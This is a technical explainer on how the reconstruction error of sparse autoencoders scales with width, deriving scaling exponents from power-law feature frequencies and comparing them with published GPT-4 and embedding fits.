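# Deriving Sparse Autoencoder Scaling Exponents from Feature Frequencies

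## Sparse autoencoders, scaling exponents and frequency distributions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a very long learned list. At each layer, a language model represents each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers, its activations, often several thousand numbers long. The individual numbers are mostly opaque on their own, but the learned directions are easier to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of these directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and found one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to discussions of neuroscience.

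The sum matches the original vector better as the list gets longer. Over a wide range, the error falls roughly as a power of the list's length, so a single exponent describes how fast it falls. Several research groups have tried to derive this exponent from assumptions about what a language model's activations contain and how often each thing occurs in text. Comparing the derived exponent with the measured one is one way to test those assumptions. It is attractive because nobody has an independent inventory of the concepts a language model uses.

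### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes N numbers from it, one for each latent, where a latent is a single unit of the autoencoder and N is its width. The decoder assigns each latent a direction in activation space, multiplies that direction by the latent's number, and adds everything up to give a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

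x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constant vectors b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂, averaged over many inputs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means one no better than that prediction.

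If an autoencoder has more latents than x has coordinates and is trained only to minimize reconstruction error, it could copy the coordinates one by one, and we would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore force most of the latents to be zero on any one input, in one of two ways. Templeton and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations (with each latent's direction scaled to length one). Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. The sparsity level k is the number of latents active on one input, which is fixed under TopK and averaged over inputs under a penalty.

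A toy example illustrates both methods. Suppose the activation vector is x = (2, 3) and the average activation is zero, so the constant vectors can be zero too. The autoencoder has two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x, which gives 2 and 3. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the larger score, so the reconstruction is (0, 3) and the squared error is 4. Predicting the average gives a squared error of 2² + 3² = 13, so the normalised error is 4/13, or about 31%.

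If we add a third latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, the highest of the three, and the decoder returns 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88). The squared error drops to 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04, or 0.3% after normalising. There is still one active latent, but the wider autoencoder has a direction closer to this input, which is how error falls with N at a fixed k.

A penalty on activations leads to the same choice. With λ = 0.1, using the new latent alone gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.40. The two old latents reproduce x exactly, but their loss is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.50, so training favours the single latent. Lowering that latent's activation from 3.6 to 3.55 reduces the loss to 0.3975 but makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Gao and colleagues give this shrinking of activations as one reason to prefer TopK.

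Greater sparsity reduces accuracy. In small experiments in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), on the third layer of a four-layer language model and with the width held at 131,072, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from about 82 to 9 and increased the normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without its k, and curves of error against width are comparable only at equal k. Gao and colleagues point out that the regularities in those curves hold only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of coordinates in x.

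### Power laws and the width exponent

A quantity follows a power law in N when it equals A × N^(−w), with A and w constant. Multiplying N by some factor then always multiplies the quantity by the same amount, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms gives

log(error) = log A − w × log N

which is a straight line with slope −w on a graph whose two axes are both logarithmic. Two points are enough to read the exponent off. Suppose the error is 0.300 at a width of 16,384 and 0.206 at 131,072, eight times wider. The slope is log(0.206/0.300) / log 8, which is −0.18, so w = 0.18.

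Measured curves usually bend. Gao and colleagues found that their fits improved substantially when they added a constant, a floor that extra width does not appear to remove. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write the resulting law in a compact form, here with w for the width exponent:

L(N, k) = A(k) × N^(−w(k)) + B(k)

The part that shrinks with N is the reducible error, and B is the floor. All three quantities depend on k. Leaving the floor out of the fit biases the exponent downwards. If we add a floor of 0.2 to the example above, the two errors become 0.500 and 0.406. The slope between them is only −0.10, although the reducible part still falls with exponent 0.18. Two published values of w may therefore differ because one fit included a floor and the other did not.

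The value 0.18 is roughly what the fit by Gao and colleagues gives for GPT-4 at k = 50. At this exponent, doubling the width removes only about 12% of the reducible error (2^(−0.18) = 0.88). Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.18), or about 47 times the width, and quartering it takes about 2,200 times. With an exponent of 0.5, halving it would take only four times the width. Small differences in w matter a great deal when w is this small. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 for autoencoders trained on text embeddings, and at 0.12 halving the error takes more than 300 times the width.

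These figures assume that each autoencoder has trained until its error stops improving. Some published curves instead plot error against computing power, with width and training time growing together, so their slopes are not values of w.

### Rank, frequency and the tail

Most explanations of why extra width helps so little begin with the observation that a few things in text are very common and a great many are rare. This is usually shown by counting how often each item occurs, sorting the items from most to least frequent, and plotting frequency against rank, the item's position in the list. For words, frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, a pattern called Zipf's law after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. A strict 1/rank rule would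 predict 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and", so "of" fits well and "and" less well.

Zipf's law is an approximation. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 English books, and the best one fitted a little over 40% of them by a standard statistical criterion. Some of the departures are systematic. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes a steeper slope among very rare words, with an exponent above two, compared with near one for common words. This complicates applying the law to autoencoders, because extra width reaches the rare end of the list.

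To see how rank and width connect, let the item at rank i have frequency

p_i = c × i^(−(1 + α))

where c is a constant and α, the frequency exponent, measures how much faster than 1/rank the frequencies fall. Strict Zipf is α = 0. Now add up the frequencies of everything beyond rank N. Because the terms fall steadily, the sum lies between two integrals of the same function, one starting at N + 1 and the other at N, which come to (c/α) × (N + 1)^(−α) and (c/α) × N^(−α). For large N the two are nearly equal, and so

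sum of p_i over all i > N ≈ (c/α) × N^(−α)

The frequency of a single item falls as i to the power −(1 + α), while the total frequency of all items beyond rank N falls only as N to the power −α. With α = 0.5, the items beyond rank 100 hold 7.6% of the total frequency and those beyond rank 400 hold 3.8%, so covering four times as many items only halves the remainder. If each latent covers one item and the error comes from the items left over, one would expect slow improvement with width. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) make this step precise in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* and derive w from α.

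The result requires α > 0, because the infinite sum diverges at α = 0. Cutting the list off at a last rank M makes the sum finite, but the remainder is then proportional to log(M/N), which on logarithmic axes is a curve that steepens as N approaches M. Common words have α close to 0, so a theory cannot simply take its exponent from word counts and needs a value of α for the contents of a language model.

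Each position in a text holds exactly one word, so word frequencies sum to one. An activation vector, however, can reflect many things at once, such as the language of the text, its topic and the grammatical role of the token. In this case p_i is the probability that item i is present, and the p_i sum to the average number of items present on an input. The tail sum is the average number of items present that are not among the N most frequent.

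### Latents and features

The items in question are features, the units of structure that a theory assumes to exist in the model's activations, whether or not any latent corresponds to them. A feature may be a single direction, present to varying degrees, or a feature manifold, whose values fill a curve or surface in several dimensions, such as a circle. Latents are the autoencoder's own units. The literature often uses "feature" for both, as Templeton and colleagues do when they call latents "features". A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), distinguishes the number of latents (the width), which the experimenter chooses, from the number of features, which is unknown.

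An autoencoder can have more latents than the features it represents, or fewer. In the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million latents, 65% were dead, meaning never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues cut the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by changing the starting weights and adding a second term to the loss, so dead latents are largely a result of how the autoencoder is trained. Other mismatches would remain even with perfect training. If two features always occur together, one latent pointing along their sum can represent both, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

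An autoencoder can also use many latents to represent little structure. In the limiting case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could have a latent for every direction and reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing anything about how the activations are organised. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features.

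Features are known for certain only in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates activations from features whose frequencies the experimenter sets, by default along a Zipf-like curve, on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow power laws. That is a reasonable guess about language models, but it is built into the benchmark, so success on the benchmark is not evidence that real features have such frequencies.

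### What a theory should predict

A derivation that yields 0.18 has some value, but a single number is easy to match when α is free to vary. One harder test is whether the theory explains how w changes with k. In the fits by Gao and colleagues, the curve gets steeper as k increases, and the text-embedding results show the same trend. A theory that derives the exponent from feature frequencies alone has no obvious way to explain this, because the frequencies depend on the model and its text, and the experimenter can change k without changing either.

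The order in which features appear as width grows is another test. If latents go to features strictly by frequency, a wider autoencoder should keep the features a narrower one found and add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this for autoencoders with near-optimal error and a suitably chosen k. They also trained autoencoders of many widths on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a match in each of five wider autoencoders, up to width 131,072. The theory requires such persistence, but this result alone does not show that the persistent latents are the most frequent features.

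Training speed would favour the same order for a separate reason. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature present with probability ρ, the average training signal to the latent's direction is proportional to ρ, so rare features are learned slowly even when there are enough latents for all of them. A missing rare feature may therefore be due to too little training, whereas a theory of optimal allocation would attribute it to too little width.

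The last quantity is the discovery count D, the number of distinct features to which an autoencoder of width N gives at least one latent. With one latent per feature, D equals N. If common features each absorb many latents, D can be far smaller than N while the error keeps falling smoothly, so an error curve alone cannot determine D. Nobody can count D directly in a real language model either, because there is no list of its features. If each live latent serves a single feature, the number of live latents is an upper bound on D, so the 34-million-latent autoencoder had found at most about 12 million features.

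## The GPT-4 scaling curve and the noise explanation

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on GPT-4 activations and fitted one formula to all the autoencoders' errors. This was the first curve that theories of the width exponent had to explain. It covers one layer of one model, and Zaher and colleagues have since measured 68 layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. This section starts with the GPT-4 curve because the same paper gave the first explanation of its shape.

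### Measuring the curve

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Gao and colleagues took activation vectors from this stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They scaled every vector to the same length so that each token counts equally in the error. Before scaling, lengths vary a great deal. In most layers of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, the vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as the others.

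The passages were only 64 tokens long. Later tokens were harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are present by then, so the error on longer texts would probably be higher than the curve suggests.

For GPT-4, the number of training tokens an autoencoder needed before its error stopped improving grew roughly as N^0.65. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to N, so total computation grows as about N^1.65. Halving the reducible error at k = 50, which takes about 47 times the width, would therefore take more than 500 times the computation. The team trained the largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, but stopped before it converged because continuing would have taken too much computation. They left it out of the series, so the exponents below come from narrower autoencoders.

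### The joint fit

The fitted formula has six constants:

L(N, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k ln N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second exponential does not contain N, so it is the floor. In the first, two terms multiply ln N, and together they give the width exponent:

w(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

The value of w is 0.163 at k = 32, 0.181 at k = 50, and 0.221 at k = 128. Each doubling of k adds about 0.03 to w.

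The formula assumes that w grows linearly with ln k, with the slope and intercept fitted to the data. At k = 1 it gives w = 0.017, or almost no benefit from width, but this is an extrapolation because the smallest k in the plotted series is 32. The published constants have two significant digits and no error bars. Rounding alone leaves w uncertain by about 0.003, and the uncertainty from the fit is probably larger.

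At k = 32, the floor is 0.199, nearly half the fitted error of 0.419 for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. Quadrupling k lowers the floor by only 11%, to 0.177.

The slope of the total error on logarithmic axes (the raw slope) is w times the share of the error that is still reducible. Here that is 0.163 × 0.525, or about 0.085, roughly half of w.

### Other models and other curves

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with the GPT-4 architecture, holding k at 32. Autoencoders trained on larger language models needed more latents to reach a given error, and their exponents were smaller. GPT-2 small fits the pattern, with an exponent of about 0.26.

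A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search engines use embeddings to find similar texts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes TopK autoencoders trained on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. The exponents at k = 16 are 0.12 and 0.13, and the table lists the others alongside the GPT-4 fit. The embedding fits have no floor, so the fair comparison is with the raw slope of the GPT-4 curve. The table gives that slope at a width of 6,144, in the middle of the range of widths for the embedding autoencoders.

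| k | GPT-4: w | GPT-4: floor | GPT-4: raw slope at N = 6,144 | Astronomy embeddings: raw slope | Machine-learning embeddings: raw slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – | – |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Compared in this way, the embedding curves are usually a little steeper than the GPT-4 curve, although they would look shallower in a comparison with w. I would not read much into the difference. The embedding autoencoders span only a factor of four in width, from 3,072 to 12,288, and all trained for about the same number of steps, so the wider ones may be further from convergence.

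The individual errors are also noisy. On the astronomy abstracts at k = 128, the error rises from 0.1033 to 0.1048 when the width goes from 4,608 to 6,144, whereas an exponent of 0.13 implies a drop of almost 4%. Because the fit covers a short range of widths, a 5% error in the value at one end moves the exponent by roughly 0.03, which is more than the dip from 0.15 to 0.13 in the astronomy column. The rise in the machine-learning column, from 0.14 to 0.18, is steadier.

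Anthropic published scaling experiments in April 2024, slightly before the OpenAI study, but they do not give a value of w. The team varied the numbers of latents and training steps for autoencoders on a four-layer language model and looked for the lowest loss at each computing budget. The loss was the squared error plus five times the penalty on activations, so sparsity could drift along the curve, and one cannot extract an exponent at fixed k from it. In related runs, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%.

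### Why noise has an exponent near zero

Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, since a wide enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything. Their hypothesized explanation is that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly with width for less structured components. The extreme case is pure noise, a vector with no preferred directions.

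One can calculate how well an autoencoder reconstructs pure noise. Let x have d independent standard normal coordinates, so that its squared length is about d. Suppose the autoencoder has N random unit directions and k = 1. The dot product of x with any one of these directions is also standard normal, and its square is the variance that the direction captures. A typical direction therefore captures about 1/d of the variance.

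The autoencoder can pick the best of the N directions. The chance that a standard normal number exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the largest of N draws sits near the value where N × exp(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t² gives 2 ln N, and therefore

error ≈ 1 − (2 ln N) / d

With d = 768, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents captures 3.1% of the variance, and one eight times wider captures 3.6%. Each doubling of the width reduces the error by about 0.2% of the variance. The exponent at any point on this curve is about 2/d, or 0.003. Under this approximation, the error reaches zero only when 2 ln N = d, which requires N to be about e^(d/2), or roughly 10^167 for d = 768, though the approximation breaks down long before that.

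More active latents help, though less than one might hope. Each of the k best directions has a squared cosine with x of about q = 2 ln(N/k) / d. Each direction also has a part that points away from x, and those parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they add error as the autoencoder sums more directions. With the best weights, what remains is

error ≈ 1 / (1 + kq)

For d = 768 and k = 32, the formula gives 0.66 at a width of 16,384 and 0.59 at 131,072, a slope of 0.05. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors with the same d and k, and measured 0.04. The formula uses random directions and a rough estimate of the largest draws, so an exact match would be a coincidence. Both slopes are far below the 0.26 that they found for GPT-2 small, whose activations also have 768 coordinates, so most of what is in those activations is clearly not noise.

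In the formula, the exponent for noise at fixed k shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. It drops from 0.05 at 768 coordinates to about 0.014 at 4,000. If some fixed share of every model's activations were noise, larger models would have shallower curves, as the GPT-4 series does. Larger models may also represent more rare things, which would have the same effect, and the published curves are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

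### How a mixture imitates a single power law

Suppose an autoencoder with 16,384 latents has an error of 0.5. A structured component with exponent 0.2 contributes 0.3, and noise with exponent 0.04 contributes the other 0.2. The total error is then 0.382 at 131,072 latents and 0.300 at 1,048,576.

On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the outer two of these three errors gives an exponent of 0.12. It misses the middle point by only 1.4%, so the data look like a clean power law. Adding a floor gives a formula that passes through all three points exactly, with w = 0.175 and a floor of 0.11. But I built the numbers without a floor, and neither component has an exponent of 0.12 or 0.175.

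The slope of a sum is the average of the components' exponents, each weighted by its share of the current error. As the width grows, the steep components shrink first and the shallow ones make up more of the remaining error, so the slope flattens. A floor fits that flattening well over a limited range, even when every component would eventually go to zero. In this example, the fit with a floor understates the exponent of the structured component (0.175 instead of 0.2). A theory of how autoencoders find structured features should probably aim for a value somewhat above the published w.

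This flexibility is also the account's main weakness, because enough components can reproduce almost any curve that flattens. Gao and colleagues do not say how much of GPT-4's activations is noise or what sets the exponent of the rest. Their hypothesis offers a reason why the curve bends, but they do not derive 0.16 or 0.22 from it.

### The error that does not shrink

If noise in the activations causes the floor, it should be visible in the error vectors. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined these vectors for a public collection of autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation x, then split the error into the part the map predicts and the remainder.

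A feature with no latent of its own still occupies a direction in the activation x, so a linear map of x can often recover it. Errors caused by the encoder's nonlinearity are harder to predict with a linear map. The linear part of the error should therefore contain most of the missing features.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and less at larger widths. In the middle layers, as the width grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed sparsity level, the linear part of the error shrank while the nonlinear part stayed a roughly constant fraction of the activation's variance. Engels and colleagues then fitted a power law with a floor to the total error at about 60 active latents. The floor was higher than the nonlinear part, so on this fit some of the linear error would also remain at any width.

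The pattern is less clear in the four other layers examined closely, where the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, though few autoencoders were available. The constant was therefore observed in only two middle layers, and extending it to very large widths is an assumption.

To interpret the split, they wrote the activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or some other structure that a few directions cannot capture. An autoencoder with N latents learns the N most common features, and its error then has three sources:

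error = dense remainder + mistakes the autoencoder introduces + features it has not learned

In this model, only the error from unlearned features shrinks with width, and that error is a tail sum like the one in the frequency account. The noise hypothesis concerns the dense remainder. The mistakes the autoencoder introduces are a separate contribution to the error floor, and they would remain even if the activations contained no noise.

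They used artificial data to test which source produces the nonlinear part. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions as the inputs, so that the true features were known, and added Gaussian noise either to these inputs (imitating a dense remainder) or to the autoencoder's outputs (imitating introduced mistakes). The estimate of the dense remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of introduced mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. The cross-correlations were 0.14 or less. By this test, the constant nonlinear part consists mostly of mistakes the autoencoder introduces, so noise in the activations would explain only the rest of the floor.

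Further evidence supports the view that the nonlinear part contains few missing features. New autoencoders trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and their latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but not large, and an autoencoder still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part.

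Two other results make me less confident in the interpretation. Engels and colleagues kept the autoencoders' directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best active latents, which should remove mistakes caused by a weak encoder. The total error fell by 3 to 5% and the nonlinear part barely changed, so choosing the active latents better removes little of the error the autoencoder introduces.

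They also repeated the artificial test with 100,000 random directions whose frequencies followed a power law, in a space of 4,000 dimensions. They added no noise and simulated narrower autoencoders by leaving out some of the directions. The method should have given a flat line but gave a parabola. The flat line in the real data therefore depends on some property of the real directions, beyond sparsity, that the random ones lack.

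Part of the floor may be noise that shrinks very slowly, and part may be a constant introduced by the autoencoder. If so, the fitted width exponent w will depend on how the fit separates the two and on how wide a range of N it covers.

### Why the sparsity level is a hard test

In the GPT-4 fit, w rises from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.22 at k = 128, for the same layer and the same text. This rise does not depend on how the floor is treated, because the raw slopes in the table also rise, from 0.10 to 0.14.

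Without further assumptions, the noise formula gives an exponent that rises with k, as in GPT-4. For d = 768 and 131,072 latents, the exponent rises from 0.05 at k = 32 to about 0.10 at k = 128, because the gain from each doubling of N applies to every active latent. Both values would be much smaller for a model with several thousand coordinates, so noise alone could not account for the 0.06 increase in GPT-4, and structured components would have to show the same trend.

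An account based only on frequencies has more difficulty. If the error is the total frequency of the features without a latent, it falls as N^(−α) and doesn't depend on k, so the exponent should be the same at every sparsity level.

A small k increases the error, since an input may contain 60 features that the autoencoder has latents for when only 32 latents can be active. But if this multiplies the reducible error by the same factor at every width, the curve moves up and its slope stays the same. If it adds the same amount at every width, it raises the floor. A small k can change w only if it affects common and rare features differently.

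This could happen if rare features tend to be weak when present. TopK keeps the largest activations, so at a small k it would often drop these features even after the autoencoder had given them latents, and the extra width would be partly wasted. At a larger k the same latents would be used more often, and the curve would be steeper. This would explain the direction of the effect, but it requires an assumption about how a feature's strength varies with its rank, which cannot be derived from frequencies alone.

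The encoder also affects the slope. At 128 active latents, Gao and colleagues found steeper curves for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders with a penalty. Both were trained on the same activations, so the feature frequencies were identical, and any difference in slope has to come from how each method selects its latents.

The trend with k also holds only up to a point. In GPT-2 small, the relationship between k and the error starts to bend at around k = 256, and at k = 512 the error becomes much less sensitive to width. At k = 512, k is two thirds of the number of coordinates, and many latents are active on a large share of inputs. Gao and colleagues suggest that these autoencoders approach a different solution, which uses the same k directions of greatest variance for almost every input. Extra latents help little in that solution, however the features are distributed.

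## Discrete features with power-law frequencies

In the simplest case where a power law in frequency produces a power law in error, every feature is a single direction that one latent can represent. Michaud and colleagues (2025) work through this case before turning to feature manifolds, and find that the error exponent is w = α.

### One latent per feature

Suppose feature i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs, always with value 1, and the features' directions are perpendicular to one another. Each feature present on an input then adds 0 to the squared error if it has a latent and 1 if it doesn't, so leaving feature i without a latent adds p_i to the average squared error.

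A second latent on the same feature would gain nothing, so the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent features. Swapping any of these for a rarer feature would raise the error. The discovery count D therefore equals N, and the tail sum for p_i = c × i^(−(1 + α)) gives the error:

error(N) = sum of p_i over all i > N ≈ (c/α) × N^(−α)

Dividing the error by the sum of all the p_i normalises it and cancels c. For α = 0.18, the normalised error is about 0.90 × N^(−0.18), which is 0.158 at a width of N = 16,384 and 0.108 at N = 131,072.

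A penalty on activations does not change the exponent. In the paper's version, a feature with a latent adds λ to the loss each time it is active, instead of 0, so each new latent lowers the loss by p_i × (1 − λ). The factor 1 − λ is the same for every feature, so it only changes the height of the loss curve.

The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, as the model assumes. Vectors with 4,000 coordinates can have at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so millions of features must overlap a little. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also set aside absorption, in which a latent for a general feature does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates in its place.

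### The quantization model

Before this idea was applied to autoencoders, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why a language model's prediction loss falls as a power of its number of parameters. They assumed that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, in order from most to least frequently used, and that these frequencies follow a power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls towards a constant with exponent α. Replacing quanta with features and parameters with latents gives the derivation above.

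They first checked the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at some network size, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

Language models gave a weaker test. Across six models from the public Pythia family, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of quanta should fall with rank as a power of −1.083. To test this prediction, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, the direction in which a small parameter change would most affect the loss on that token. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This is compatible with a loss exponent of 0.083, but also with any width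 exponent in the GPT-4 fit.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the quantization model on AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four, its networks had lower loss on common positions than on rare ones, which is consistent with the model, even though the rare positions were easier for a conventional solver. But the loss rose smoothly with rank, whereas the model predicts a step from learned to unlearned, and Neumann and Gros suggest that board positions are not independent skills. The frequencies of positions also fell with exponents of only 0.8 to 1.0, so α ≤ 0 and the formula w = α does not apply.

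### Exact Zipf frequencies and finite lists

At α = 0 the list of features has to end at some rank M, and the normalised error is then close to

error(N) ≈ ln(M/N) / (ln M + 0.58)

which is a straight line in log N. With a billion features, the error is 0.54 at N = 10,000, 0.43 at 100,000 and 0.32 at 1,000,000. Every tenfold increase in width removes the same 0.11. In the fitted GPT-4 curve at k = 50, by contrast, each tenfold increase removes about a third less than the one before it.

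Real word counts fall below this boundary. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 for two text collections, or α of about −0.06. The paper's model predicts the next word from the current one through a bottleneck of limited width. When the exponent is below one and the vocabulary is large, the error stays near its starting value until the width reaches a fixed fraction of the vocabulary size.

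A finite list also matters when α is positive, because the sum stops at M and the error becomes proportional to N^(−α) − M^(−α). The subtracted term bends the curve down on logarithmic axes, and the slope at width N is α / (1 − (N/M)^α). The table gives this slope, or 1/ln(M/N) when α = 0, for four cases.

| α | Number of features | Slope at N = 16,384 | Slope at N = 131,072 | Slope at N = 1,048,576 |
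|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | unlimited | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.18 | 1 billion | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 33 million | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Even a billion features are too few for the slope to settle at α. If α is 0.18, the slope at a width of 131,072 comes within 10% of α only when there are at least about 80 billion features. Exact Zipf frequencies (α = 0) with 33 million features give a slope of 0.18 at that width, so a single measured slope does not determine α.

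A finite list of features, unlike an unlimited one, would make the error curve steepen as N grows. Measured curves flatten instead, but a floor in the error could hide the steepening, because the fit has to divide the error between a floor and a power law. Telling the two cases apart would require a wide range of N and an independent estimate of the floor.

### Frequency times squared magnitude

So far every feature has had the value 1. If feature i has the value m_i when it is present, leaving it out adds p_i × m_i² to the expected squared error, so an optimal autoencoder assigns latents to features in decreasing order of this product. Missing a feature present on 1% of inputs with value 1 adds 0.010, while missing one present on 0.1% of inputs with value 4 adds 0.016, so the rarer feature gets a latent first.

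A penalty on activations shifts the order further. The best activation for a feature of value m is m − λ/2, and the latent lowers the loss by p × (m − λ/2)². With λ = 0.1, this reduction is 90% of what it would be without the penalty for a feature of value 1, but only 56% for a feature of value 0.2. Features with values below 0.05 never get a latent at this λ, however common they are. Shrinkage also leaves an error of λ²/4 whenever a feature with a latent is present, which adds a small floor to the reconstruction error.

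Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, separate the two ingredients in a model of how a network's loss depends on its training data. They give a feature's frequency one exponent and the error caused by missing it another. In the notation used here, frequency falls with rank as i^(−(1 + α)) and the cost of missing a feature as i^(−(1 + γ)), where γ is a new exponent for importance. The error from features without latents is a tail sum of costs, so

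w = γ

and w = α holds only if magnitude does not change systematically with rank. If rare features are weaker than common ones, γ is larger than α and the error falls faster than the frequencies imply. If they are stronger, it falls more slowly.

This makes a small positive w much easier to explain. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, so that α = 0, and the squared magnitude falls as i^(−0.18), then the width exponent is 0.18. The magnitude itself falls by a factor of only about 3.5 between rank 1 and rank 1,000,000. This also means that predicting w would require knowing the magnitudes as well as α.

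### When training tokens are the limit

An autoencoder can also miss a feature because it has seen too few examples of it. Let T be the number of training tokens, and suppose that learning a feature takes some fixed number of occurrences τ. Feature i occurs about T × p_i times, so the rarest feature learned has p_i = τ/T. Its rank is proportional to (T/τ)^(1/(1 + α)). Substituting this rank for N in the tail sum gives

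error ∝ T^(−α/(1 + α))

With α = 0.18, the exponent is 0.153, so halving the error takes about 94 times as many tokens, compared with 47 times as many latents when width is the limit.

Marcus Hutter derived this exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), before the quantization model. In his version, a single occurrence is enough to learn a feature. His plots for α = 1 and α = 0.1 correspond to exponents of 0.5 and 0.09. A single run can stray far from the average curve because whether a rare feature appears depends on chance. The 2023 paper by Michaud and colleagues reduces this variation by requiring many occurrences. Replacing the sharp threshold with the actual probability of seeing a feature at least once lowers the predicted error by about 7% at α = 0.18 and leaves the exponent unchanged.

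The result depends on unequal frequencies. If M features were all equally common, the share of features still unseen after T draws would be e^(−T/M), as *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows, so the curve would be exponential. A power law in the amount of data can also have other causes. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied artificial data built by layers of rules. In classification, making the low-level features Zipf-distributed turned an S-shaped learning curve into a power law. In next-token prediction, the curve was already a power law with equal frequencies, and the Zipf distribution did not change how it fell at large amounts of data.

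Importance also affects Zhao and Ren's result, which becomes an error proportional to T^(−γ/(1 + α)) with separate exponents. The width exponent depends only on γ, while the token exponent depends on both γ and α, so measuring both curves on the same activations would separate the effects of frequency and magnitude. For example, a width exponent of 0.18 and a token exponent of 0.12 would give α = 0.5.

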